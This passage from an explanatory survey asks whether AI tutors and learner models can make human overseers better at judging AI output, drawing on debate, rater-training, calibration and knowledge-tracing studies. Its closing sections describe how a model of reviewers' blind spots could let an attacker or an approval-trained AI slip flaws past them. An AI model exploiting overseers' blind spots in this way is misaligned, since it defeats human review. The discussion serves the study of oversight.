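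On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, including when it was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it. In a subject like surgery or evidence law, finding no contradiction is weak evidence for a layperson, who may not recognise one when they read it. The tutor in the invoice lesson avoided part of this problem by withholding its verdict until the reviewer had looked for the missing check.

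Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores were much more spread out. The best two got 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while the worst two got 50% and 58%. This group is tiny and was not randomly assigned. Still, seeing the AI's answer first may pull both strong and weak participants towards the AI's accuracy. That would help the weak ones today but hold back the strong ones, whom an employer would most want as overseers.

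Neither experiment included an unassisted test afterwards. The freelancers may have learned a good deal about evidence law in those weeks, or nothing.

### Debate in front of human judges

Reading two opposing cases did little for the DeepMind raters, but each side made only one statement and neither replied to the other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller form of debate. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about scientific and technological developments little known to the public. In the basic version, participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, and chose again.

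Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but the group had started well below chance. Its final score, from roughly 90 people, is not clearly better than guessing or than the comparison group's final score.

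The adviser was also an easy baseline to beat, because the researchers made it argue for the false statement half of the time. People who always believed it would have scored 50%. Real assistants choose their own answers and are usually right more often than that. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than by simply consulting a leading model that picks its own answer, and Carro's experiment does not provide one.

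In another version of the experiment, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. The debate might be about American policy towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, and the later question might be whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

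Carro and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the benefit of debate transfers, because the final scores in the two versions were nearly the same. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 percentage points, too wide to show that the scores were equal. Even a clear result would have shown only that people carried over a fact, such as that supersonic airliners existed. An overseer needs to get better at judging arguments, including on topics nobody has debated for them, but nobody in these experiments took an unassisted test on a new topic.

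Earlier trials of debate had mixed results. Carro and colleagues report that short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories. In a later trial, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see. Quotations from a hidden text give the judge new evidence, as the fact-checker's did.

### Critiques, and the loss of independent opinions

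AI critiques can also help people find errors in a piece of work. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study of CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in code. The model outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

Reviewers who have all read the same AI critique may also agree with one another because they make the same mistakes. This could make combining their votes less useful, since voting works when people make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues got their best results by combining several judges' votes after a debate, giving more weight to confident judges. This raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, and letting the judges talk to each other did not raise it further.

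*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people assessed the same AI critique of a research paper and rated the paper. Because they shared a critique, their ratings may not be independent. A firm that has three reviewers check each release should find out whether their checks are still independent once they share an AI assistant.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) did look at how well people judged news alone. Participants discussed news items with an AI and readily accepted its help. Over four weeks, their own ability to detect fake news declined, while their ability to recognise real news stayed the same. They also came to agree with the AI more passively. If they missed more fakes without accepting more of the real news, they had become worse at telling the two apart.

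### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can reject a flawed answer without having found the flaw. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that oversight studies have mostly measured whether the judge's verdict was correct and paid much less attention to whether the judge identified the real error. For example, a judge who rejects answers that sound too confident may score well at first, then miss flawed answers once a model learns to sound modest.

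To make better tests possible, the researchers assembled collections of correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban. Experts marked where the error is, or described it, for most of the flawed solutions. One set of programming items contains arguments that reach the correct verdict on a piece of code but give the wrong reason. The researchers used the collections to test AI models, but people could take the same tests.

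Tutored reviewers could be asked to mark the faulty line as well as give a verdict. This would distinguish a reviewer who noticed that the invoice code never checks whose invoice it is from one who rejected the code because it looked complicated.

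## Can judgment itself be trained?

In most tutoring trials, tutors teach people to solve problems, whereas an overseer has to find the errors in somebody else's solution. To learn whether an AI can teach this skill, researchers could take people who evaluate AI output, give a random half an AI tutor, and later test everyone without it. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a trial.

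One of the studies closest to this question had discouraging results. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, the 67 people who discussed news items with an AI were 21% more accurate on average during those sessions. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the AI was 15.3% lower than at the start. The study compares the same people at two times, so harder items or boredom could explain some of the fall. The conversations were also about the items people were judging, so the AI was more like an assistant than a tutor.

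Researchers have more experience of training other kinds of judges, such as managers who rate their staff and people who look for cancerous cells.

### Learning to score like the trainer

Organisational psychologists have spent decades trying to make managers rate employees more accurately. One of their most successful methods is frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a shared standard through scored examples. The trainer explains each aspect of the job, describes good and bad performance, and shows a video of somebody at work. The raters score the video, learn the experts' scores, and discuss the differences. A session can take less than an hour. *Teaching raters to see* describes similar steps for people who assess trainees in medicine and other health professions.

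Two meta-analyses found that the method makes raters more accurate. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) found an average gain of 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the first with more than four times as many studies and found an average gain of 0.50, which is still a good result for a short course. Both averages are as reported by Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (2019).

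The gain is probably more than a change in leniency. Roch and colleagues found that Borman's differential accuracy was among the accuracy measures that training improved most. This measure correlates a rater's scores with the experts' scores across the people rated, so it doesn't change if the rater adds a point to everybody's score or takes one off.

However, "accuracy" in this research means closeness to the experts' scores, which psychologists call true scores. Suppose a firm trains code reviewers this way, and its senior engineers wrongly believe that a login check is enough to control who may see an invoice. They score the faulty invoice code 4 out of 5. A reviewer who gave it 2 before the training and 4 afterwards now matches the true score exactly. The researchers would record this as learning, though the reviewer now approves of code that exposes customers' invoices.

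The experts' scores need independent support, as does any other answer key for facts and skills. Without it, raters will appear to improve whether the tutor taught them or steered them.

An older method, rater error training, warns people about common biases such as leniency or the halo effect, in which one strong impression affects every score. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that the training reduces these biases but can also make ratings less accurate. A rater who has learned that most raters are too generous may lower every score, even the deserved high ones, which would shift the rater's criterion without improving sensitivity.

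In an experiment with 85 students, Rosales Sánchez and colleagues found that the groups taught about biases knew more about them. But only the group that received every type of training did better than the others at matching experts' ratings of an employee's work tasks. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and students joined according to when they were free, so the result is tentative. Still, a firm could easily meet the EU's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias with a course that teaches them about the bias but doesn't improve their judgment.

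### A surgical tutor and the skills it didn't teach

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) at McGill University tested an AI tutor against two standards, one applied by a machine and the other by human experts. They randomly assigned 70 medical students to three groups. All the students practised removing a simulated brain tumour five times, then attempted a more realistic operation. Between practice attempts, one group got feedback from the AI tutor, one got it remotely from a senior neurosurgery resident, and one got none.

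The tutor taught four measurable criteria: bleeding, the force applied with the weaker hand, that hand's acceleration, and the distance between the two instruments. A second algorithm scored the operations from the simulator's recordings, on a scale from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). Experts also rated videos of the realistic operation out of 7, without knowing which group each student was in.

| | AI tutor | Human instructor | No feedback |
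| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine's score, last practice attempt | 0.14 | −0.62 | −0.56 |
| Experts' rating, realistic operation | 4.63 | 4.40 | 3.86 |

The AI tutor's students also scored much higher than the instructors' students on the machine's score in the realistic operation, by 0.53 points. The human instructors did not know which measurements the machine used, so they could not teach to them. The experts' overall ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the instructors had used a version of the experts' rating scale when giving feedback.

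A year later, the team used 180 measurements to compare the AI tutor's students with students who had no feedback (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023, *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*). They found 52 changes that the tutor was not designed to teach and that did not occur in the other group. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about nine significant changes among 180 measurements, so most of the 52 were probably real.

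Some of the changes were improvements. The AI tutor's students damaged less healthy tissue and reached the level of 14 practising neurosurgeons on that measure. But compared with students who received no feedback, they moved their stronger hand more slowly, and their rate of tumour removal was lower by about a third of the neurosurgeons' average rate. Both changes took them further from the neurosurgeons' performance.

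The slowness may not have been a fault, since a beginner working near healthy brain tissue has good reason to take their time. The experts even gave the AI tutor's students higher marks for economy of movement than they gave the students without feedback. A similar trade-off could easily arise in code review. A tutor that drills reviewers on four kinds of flaw might make them slower, or more careless about a fifth, and a test that covered only those four would not reveal this.

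Later trials have not shown that AI teaches surgery much better than people do. Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, pooled four studies with 268 participants. AI tutoring raised experts' ratings by 0.20 points compared with expert instruction (95% interval 0.01 to 0.39). They consider this evidence weak because it depends on a single study with a high risk of bias.

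### Many labelled cases, and knowing how sure to be

Doctors who read scans learn partly by seeing many cases and finding out the correct diagnosis for each. An AI could supply overseers with labelled cases in the same way and show how certain it is of each label.

In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells, learning the right answer after each one. They then practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, and finally took a test without feedback or AI. They classified 67–70% of the cells correctly at the start and did roughly three percentage points better on the test. The study had no group that practised without the AI, so we can't tell whether the feedback or the AI's answers produced the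 gain.

The experiment was mainly about calibration, which means being as sure as one's record justifies. When a well-calibrated reviewer is 90% sure of a series of verdicts, nine in ten of them are right. Psychologists often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true (1 or 0). Lower is better, and the score has three parts:

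Brier score = calibration error − resolution + p(1 − p)

Researchers calculate the first two by grouping judgments by the probability people stated. Calibration error is the average squared gap between that probability and the share of cells in the group that were blasts. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the overall share of blasts, p, so it measures how well people separate the two kinds of cell. Half of the cells were blasts, which makes the last term 0.25. Somebody who answered "50%" every time would be perfectly calibrated, have no resolution and score 0.25.

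The participants who later improved most began with a calibration error of 0.063 and a resolution of 0.058, which gives a Brier score of about 0.255. They put 70% of the cells in the right category, but they were so overconfident that they scored slightly worse than if they had answered "50%" every time. Across all the groups, almost half of the answers were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher.

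The researchers showed the AI's answers in three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were less extreme than its accuracy warranted. Another saw probabilities corrected to match its real accuracy, so most were close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only its verdicts. The first group cut its calibration error to 0.041, while the other two did not improve. The first group's resolution also rose slightly, but the increase was not clearly larger than in the other groups.

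These people had mostly learned to be less sure of themselves, and had not clearly become better than the other groups at recognising blasts. Being less sure is still useful to an overseer, because a reviewer who knows when they are guessing can ask a colleague. But this change came from the version of the AI that misstated its own reliability. A tutor could make people needlessly cautious about their own judgment in the same way.

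Earlier calibration courses, including some for forecasters, mostly combined expert instruction with feedback on each person's record, which can take 100 or more judgments to establish. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, telling people the right answer after each judgment does not by itself improve their calibration, so overseers may need more than practice on labelled cases to learn how sure to be.

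Better self-knowledge may also fail to protect people from a misleading AI. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) re-examines an experiment on logical reasoning in which some participants took a tutorial about their own performance. Among those who had misjudged themselves at first, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 to 1.14. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because people selected for a bad first estimate tend to make a better second one. When the AI gave misleading advice, the tutorial had no clear effect on how often people reached the right answer (an estimated change of −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8.9 to +6.0).

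### More discerning, or more suspicious?

Training people to detect fakes can easily make them distrust everything, as it did in most experiments with the Bad News game. One way to guard against this is to show people two items together and ask which is fake. Suspicion alone doesn't help them here, because they have to pick exactly one of the two.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) used this design. The researchers showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. About half, chosen at random, learned the answer after every pair, while the others had to wait until the end. The paper concludes that immediate feedback can teach people to tell the texts apart and help them judge how well they are doing. Feedback also corrected participants' wrong ideas about AI's style, such as how rigid it is. They became more discerning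 about GPT-4o's writing, but a newer model might write quite differently, and the cues they had learned could then mislead them.

Other researchers compare how believable people find true and false claims. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) mainly measures the gap between the two average ratings. It also reports a check based only on how people rank the claims, which a uniform rise in distrust would not change. The researchers first tried their briefing on GPT-4o-mini, which played the part of American adults. On claims where the model had no reliable facts to go on, the gap was 0.28 points without the briefing, and the full briefing widened it by 1.38 points. This result comes from a language model following instructions, so it is weak evidence about what people would learn.

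A study in a French school came closer to an overseer's work, because the pupils had to judge a chatbot's answers. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave some classes a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. Two days later, 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupils had to decide whether to use it. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

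| | Rejected incomplete prompts | Rejected good prompts | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workshop | 48.5% | 25.6% | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| No workshop | 33.3% | 20.8% | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The last two columns come from applying the usual formulas to each group's overall rates. They suggest that pupils from the workshop were both more discerning and less lenient, but Clerc and colleagues could clearly establish only that these pupils rejected more prompts overall. The difference in how the workshop affected good and bad prompts was not statistically significant.

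What the pupils did next is better evidence of discernment. When they judged whether the chatbot's answers were correct, those from the workshop distinguished more sharply between answers to good prompts and answers to incomplete ones. After accepting an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. However, human teachers led the workshop, not an AI tutor. The groups may also have differed from the start, because the school assigned whole classes by timetable and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test.

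### Learning where a particular AI fails

An overseer could also learn the weak points of the system they supervise, which researchers call onboarding. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their program records how people work with an AI and looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on it too much or too little. A language model describes each group in words, and new users learn from examples whether to use or ignore the AI in those cases.

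Researchers tested this by asking people to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs. People alone got 78.5% right, the AI alone 79.0%, and people with the AI 77.2%. After onboarding, people with the AI got 82.6%. They also took the AI's answer more often, on 25.5% of the photographs instead of 16.5%, so learning about its failures did not simply make them rely on it less. Everyone who was onboarded had the AI during the test, and the main results don't separate out the photographs it got wrong. The gain could therefore come from following good advice more often, rejecting bad advice, or both.

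Onboarding made no difference on multiple-choice exam questions, where people with GPT-3.5 got 75.0% right without it and 74.4% with it. Looking for the reason, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, found that the model did have weak subjects that people could learn about, but the program often described them poorly. They also argue that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may know that the AI is bad at statistics and still be unable to answer the statistics question.

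Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, which questions they would use the AI for. After a lesson, 18 of them got better at anticipating its failures, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). But they saw the same 20 questions before and after the lesson, and there was no comparison group that skipped it, so some of the gain may come from practice. DeepMind's fact-checkers, after all, seem to have improved without a lesson.

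The lesson also made participants worse at anticipating the AI's failures in four subjects. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, for example, and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. They seem to have applied descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to questions that the descriptions did not fit. A code reviewer who learns that a model is "good at database queries" could make the same mistake by trusting a query that returns other customers' records.

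Knowledge of this kind also goes out of date. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for skills on which a model made at least one mistake for every two correct answers. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. If later models' mistakes are even less concentrated in particular skills, tutors will have fewer simple rules to teach, and reviewers will depend more on their ability to check the work itself.

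Whoever chooses the examples also has a good deal of power over the learner. In an earlier study, Mozannar's group taught people when to overrule an AI by showing them cases it got right and wrong. Their paper, *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), warns that anyone who faked the AI's answers in the lesson could teach workers any rule they liked, including one that made them rely on the AI in high-stakes work. A supplier that trained its customers' reviewers could mislead them without faking anything, by leaving out the cases its model gets wrong.

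## How does a tutor work out what its learner knows?

A tutor that knew nothing about the code reviewer would have to teach every kind of flaw from the beginning, including those the reviewer has caught for years. Many tutoring programs avoid this by keeping a learner model, a running estimate of what the learner knows and where they go wrong. They base this estimate on the learner's answers, which are imperfect evidence because people sometimes answer correctly by luck or wrongly through carelessness.

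### Bayesian knowledge tracing

The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1994. It assumes that a learner either has a skill or lacks it, and it keeps a probability, P(L), that they have it. As *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) explains, tutoring programs use this probability to decide when a learner has mastered one skill and should move to the next. The method needs four numbers for each skill, which programs such as *pyBKT* (2021) estimate from earlier learners' answers:

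- The prior is the probability that a learner has the skill before the first question.
- The learning rate, T, is the probability that someone who lacks the skill picks it up from one exercise.
- The slip probability, S, is the chance that someone who has the skill still answers wrongly.
- The guess probability, G, is the chance that someone who lacks the skill answers correctly anyway.

After each answer, the tutor updates P(L) in two steps, which *Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (2018) sets out. The first step uses one of two formulas, depending on the answer:

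P(L | correct) = P(L)(1 − S) / [P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G]

P(L | wrong) = P(L)S / [P(L)S + (1 − P(L))(1 − G)]

The second step allows for the chance that the learner picked up the skill from the exercise:

new P(L) = P(L | answer) + (1 − P(L | answer))T

Suppose the skill is noticing that code never checks who owns a record. The prior is 0.30, the learning rate 0.10, the slip probability 0.10 and the guess probability 0.20. The reviewer answers the first item correctly. The chance of having the skill and answering correctly is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and the chance of lacking it and guessing correctly is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. The estimate therefore rises to 0.27 / 0.41, or 0.66, and the learning step raises it to 0.69. A wrong answer would have cut the estimate to 0.05, and the learning step would then have raised it to 0.15.

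The standard method assumes that skills are independent, that nobody forgets them and that the same four numbers suit every learner. The assumption about forgetting fits overseers poorly, because they may go months without seeing a particular flaw. *StanBKT* (2026) includes a probability of forgetting.

Someone also has to decide what counts as one skill. Adak and colleagues warn that a wrong or overly coarse list of skills can produce estimates that are consistent but educationally wrong. For example, if a tutor treated "access control" as a single skill, it could give full marks to a reviewer who always checks for a login but never checks ownership.

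### Why a tutor should ask where the flaw is

A guess probability of 0.20 would suit a question with five plausible answers, such as which of five functions contains the flaw. If the reviewer only has to say "flawed" or "sound", somebody who can't tell the difference will be right about half the time. The guess probability is then about 0.50, and a correct answer is much weaker evidence that the reviewer can spot a flaw.

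| | Guess 0.20 | Guess 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate before the answer | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After one correct answer | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| After the learning step | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Correct answers in a row needed to pass 0.95 | 3 | 6 |

A tutor should ask the reviewer where the flaw is or how an attacker would exploit it. When the code is sound, it can ask which line makes it safe. A tutor that asks only for verdicts needs twice as many practice items to become equally sure that the reviewer has the skill.

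If the tutor shows mostly flawed code, even a guess probability of 0.50 is too low for a reviewer who rejects almost everything. The tutor could use separate guess probabilities for flawed and sound code, based on how often the reviewer rejects code in general.

### Deep knowledge tracing

Deep knowledge tracing, which Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a neural network instead of four numbers per skill. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a typical version in *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*. After each exercise, the network takes in which skill the learner practised and whether the answer was right, and updates its memory of everything the learner has done so far. For every skill, it then estimates the probability that the learner would get the next question right. During training, a program compares these predictions with what learners did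 next and adjusts the network to reduce the errors.

The network can learn that progress in one skill tends to go with progress in another, which the standard Bayesian method ignores. But the network's memory is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, which makes it harder to find out why an estimate is low.

Hooshyar and colleagues trained such a network on school mathematics and compared it with Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024. They measured each model's AUC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The network scored 0.83 and the language model 0.69, which rose to 0.77 after extra training on pupils' records. The language model saw question numbers and the names of skills but not the questions themselves, so it could make little use of its ability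 to read.

Each model's estimate often moved the wrong way, such as falling after a correct answer. This happened in 50% of the language model's updates, or 45% after the extra training, and in 41% of the specialised network's updates. The 41% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the network's updates as stable and directionally correct. A reviewer who found the flaw and then saw their score fall would have good reason to distrust the tutor.

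The network also needed a lot of data, over 320,000 answers from 5,784 pupils. An employer with forty reviewers would have far less, and would probably do better with the Bayesian method, using numbers that experienced reviewers had helped to set.

### Estimating knowledge from a conversation

A language-model tutor can use much more than right and wrong answers. If a reviewer writes "it's fine, they have to log in first", that sentence reveals the misconception. In most tests, however, language models have been poor at estimating what a particular learner knows.

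*Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Eedi, tested how well models could predict whether pupils would get their next mathematics question right. Three specialised tracing models were right 72–73% of the time. GPT-4o mini was right 59% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 66.5%, and neither did better than a simple rule that ignored the individual pupil. Both are small models that are now well out of date. The specialised models beat the simple rule by only about six percentage points, so individual answers are hard to predict by any method.

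In *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026), four larger open-weight models did only one to five points better than always predicting "correct". One of them, Llama 3.3, correctly predicted 85.4% of pupils' right answers but only 12.6% of their wrong ones, so it predicted success about equally often whether the pupil succeeded or failed. A tutor with this bias towards predicting success would clear reviewers for work they cannot check.

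All four models also did worse than chance at picking which of two problems better separates strong pupils from weak ones. Choosing good test items requires this ability, so people should choose them using real reviewers' results instead of leaving the choice to the model.

Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, trained a language model specifically to trace knowledge through a conversation. Their system asks the model to describe the learner's ability as "good" or "bad", and turns the model's relative preference for the two words into an ability score, θ. It does the same with "hard" and "easy" to get the difficulty of the tutor's next question, d. It then calculates:

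P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − d)))

The number α, which is fitted in training, controls how sharply the probability changes with the gap between ability and difficulty. Because the two scores are separate, a tutor can treat failure on a very hard question as weak evidence of ignorance. People can also read the scores, and the system was still slightly more accurate than an earlier one without readable scores.

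Even so, its AUC was only 0.65 on real tutoring conversations, compared with 0.77 on conversations in which GPT-3.5 played the student. The two sets also differ in other ways, but developers who test a learner model only on simulated learners may overestimate how well it works with real ones.

More recent models still have trouble working out why a learner went wrong. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on 100 errors from real mathematics tutoring. The models had to choose between five causes, such as a mistaken idea or a slip in arithmetic, or say that the transcript did not contain enough information. Agreement was measured with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored 0.76–0.78 with one another but only 0.52–0.60 with the verdicts that two human raters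 had settled on. The models tended to diagnose mistaken ideas where the humans did not.

The human verdicts are also imperfect, since the two raters had a kappa of only 0.59 before they discussed their disagreements. But the result shows that a second AI is a weak check on a tutor's diagnosis, because the models share tendencies that the humans don't. In code review, a tutor with the same tendency might mistake a reviewer who was hurrying for one who doesn't understand access control, and assign an unnecessary lesson.

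### Does the help change when a learner stays stuck?

An accurate estimate of what a learner knows helps only if the tutor adapts its teaching to it. Of the 88 studies of language-model tutors that Adak and colleagues examined, only 20 had an explicit learner model, and 14 of those used it to choose what the tutor did next. Only nine also had an explicit teaching policy and measured a later result for the learner or the task.

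Hooshyar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Borchers and Shou removed one piece of information at a time, such as the learner's mistakes or the relevant hint, from 75 real tutoring situations to see whether the tutor's reply changed. With GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, replies changed detectably only when the learner's mistakes were removed. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) cites GuideEval, a benchmark on which language models also failed to adapt their guidance to the learner's state of understanding.

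*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) looked at 1,260 sessions in which university students planned solutions to chemistry problems with a GPT-4o tutor. It counted a student as stuck after an error, an expression of doubt or a request for help. The first time students got stuck, 39.7% gave a fully correct answer on their next turn. By the sixth stuck turn in a row, only 18.8% did.

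After one of the tutor's scripted questions failed, 28.1% of students recovered on the next turn if the tutor asked another, and 39.8% did if it addressed their error instead. The second figure comes from only 88 cases, and the comparison was not randomised, so the students or their mistakes may have differed. Still, questions seemed to help most when students first got stuck, while addressing the error seemed to become relatively more useful later.

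Forbidding a tutor to give answers isn't enough to solve this. Ahtisham and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 150 of these moments when a student was stuck and told it to guide students without giving the answer. It replied with a question every time. The original tutor, which had detailed instructions on how to teach, also gave hints, corrected errors and checked understanding. A reviewer who has failed three times to see what the invoice code lets a caller do needs more than another question. The tutor could point to the line that fetches the file, or explain which check is missing.

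### Modelling what an overseer believes

Alignment researchers have proposed modelling overseers for a different purpose, to interpret their feedback correctly. RLHF normally treats an overseer's approval as approval of what the AI did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest treating it as approval of what the overseer believes the AI did. In their example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed from their angle to be holding it. A developer who knew this could use their approval to reward grasping instead of hovering.

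In the mathematical version, every output has features, such as "contains a vulnerability" or "is simple". Each feature is really present to some degree, λ, and the overseer believes it is present to some degree, ε. The overseer also attaches a value, R, to each feature. Then, adding over all the features:

rating the overseer gives = Σ ε × R

rating the output deserves = Σ λ × R

If a developer knows ε and has enough ratings, they can solve the first equation for R and put R into the second to find what the overseer would have said with a correct view of the output.

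One of Lang and Forré's examples is close to the code reviewer's case. An evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because the evaluator never believes that any of the code is vulnerable, the ratings can't be used to infer how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities. A reward that encourages the AI to write vulnerable code fits the ratings just as well as one that penalises it. The problem disappears if the evaluator also rates a fifth piece of code and notices its vulnerability.

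Suppose this evaluator gives 1 point to plain, valid code and −4 to similar code with a vulnerability they notice. They evidently value validity at 1 and a vulnerability at −5. The code with the missed vulnerability also got 1 point, but it deserved −4. A developer could correct that rating even though the evaluator never found the flaw.

Unless the developer has other information about the evaluator's values, this approach works only if the evaluator notices each kind of flaw that matters at least some of the time. That is a good reason to combine it with teaching. A tutor would only need to help reviewers catch some missing ownership checks, because catching those would reveal how much they object to the rest.

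However, teaching makes the belief model outdated. If a reviewer learned to spot the vulnerability and lowered that rating from 1 to −4, a developer still using the old model would conclude that the reviewer had come to dislike valid code.

The hardest part is finding λ and ε. Lang and Forré suggest taking λ from the internal workings of a very capable AI, and ε from the same AI when prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or from an earlier, less capable version. They call this speculative, and the paper contains no experiments. The tests on pupils are a reason for doubt, because an AI as optimistic about evaluators as Llama 3.3 was about pupils would assume they had noticed flaws they had missed. A developer would then take the evaluators' approval to mean that they don't mind such flaws.

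### The same map for a tutor and an attacker

If a learner model shows which flaws a reviewer can't detect, a tutor can use it to decide what to teach next, but anyone who wants to get bad code approved can also use it to choose which flaws to include. In Lang and Forré's example, the feature that the evaluator never notices is the obvious one to teach next, but an AI could also add it to its code without losing any approval.

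Suppose there are five equally common kinds of flaw, and a reviewer misses 5% of the flaws in each of four kinds and 80% in the fifth, or 20% overall. An attacker who knew only this average and chose a kind of flaw at random would succeed one time in five. An attacker with the learner model would choose the fifth kind and succeed four times in five. If the attacker could also choose among several reviewers, the attacker's odds would be better still.

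An AI could learn to exploit its overseers' blind spots without a human attacker. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward imitated students' simple tests, so it was in effect a crude model of what those students would check. Training an AI to win approval from a more detailed model of its overseers would reward it for finding their blind spots more precisely. Such a model might also help an AI choose arguments that suit a particular reviewer, though how much personalisation adds to persuasion is a separate question.

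Removing names from the data does little to stop an attacker from using it. If most reviewers miss the same flaw, the attacker does not need to know who will check the code. A summary of the whole team's weaknesses may be more useful to an attacker than one person's record, even though it might look harmless from a privacy standpoint.

### Who should be able to read the model?

One safeguard is for the tutor to show learners its model of what they know. Education researchers call this an open learner model, and *TrueReason* (2025) cites work on these by Bull and Kay from as early as 2008. In the strongest versions, learners can also contest the model. This gives a reviewer some protection against a tutor that has misjudged them or that undermines their confidence.

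In the worked example, one wrong answer would lower the tutor's estimate of the reviewer's knowledge from 0.69 back to 0.30. The reviewer might object that they knew about ownership checks and had only read too fast. The tutor shouldn't simply accept this, because overconfident reviewers would then skip the lessons they most need. It can ask another question, and a correct answer would bring the estimate back to 0.69.

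Showing reviewers the tutor's estimates of their skill also makes those estimates less accurate. A reviewer who sees a low score for ownership checks just before a practice session will look for missing ownership checks and find more of them than they would in ordinary work, so the tutor will overestimate their skill. The tutor could show the estimates only after a session and mix several kinds of flaw into the next one.

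An open model is also of little use if nobody can tell where its figures came from. With Bayesian tracing, a reviewer can trace every change to a particular answer. A language model can give a fluent explanation of its assessment of a learner, but Hooshyar and colleagues warn that the explanation need not reflect how the model reached that assessment. A readable method may be somewhat less accurate, although Huang and colleagues' system suggests that the loss can be small or nil.

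Other safeguards limit who else can read the tutor's model of the learner. The AI systems under review and the teams that train them don't need it. Withholding it from them is awkward when the same company supplies both the tutor and the code-writing AI, and the employer would have to insist that lesson records never be used as training data. Managers have more reason to see the model, because they need to know who can safely check what. But reviewers who expect a manager to read every mistake may guess less openly or get help from a colleague, which would make the tutor's estimates less accurate.

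An employer could even withhold the learner model from the tutor. A separate program would hold the estimates, choose each exercise and pass only that exercise to the tutor. The tutor then could not refer to the reviewer's past mistakes when explaining a new one. The protection would also be incomplete. The tutor could still infer a good deal from the reviewer's answers during the lesson, and a language model may form an internal representation of its user that access rules don't cover.

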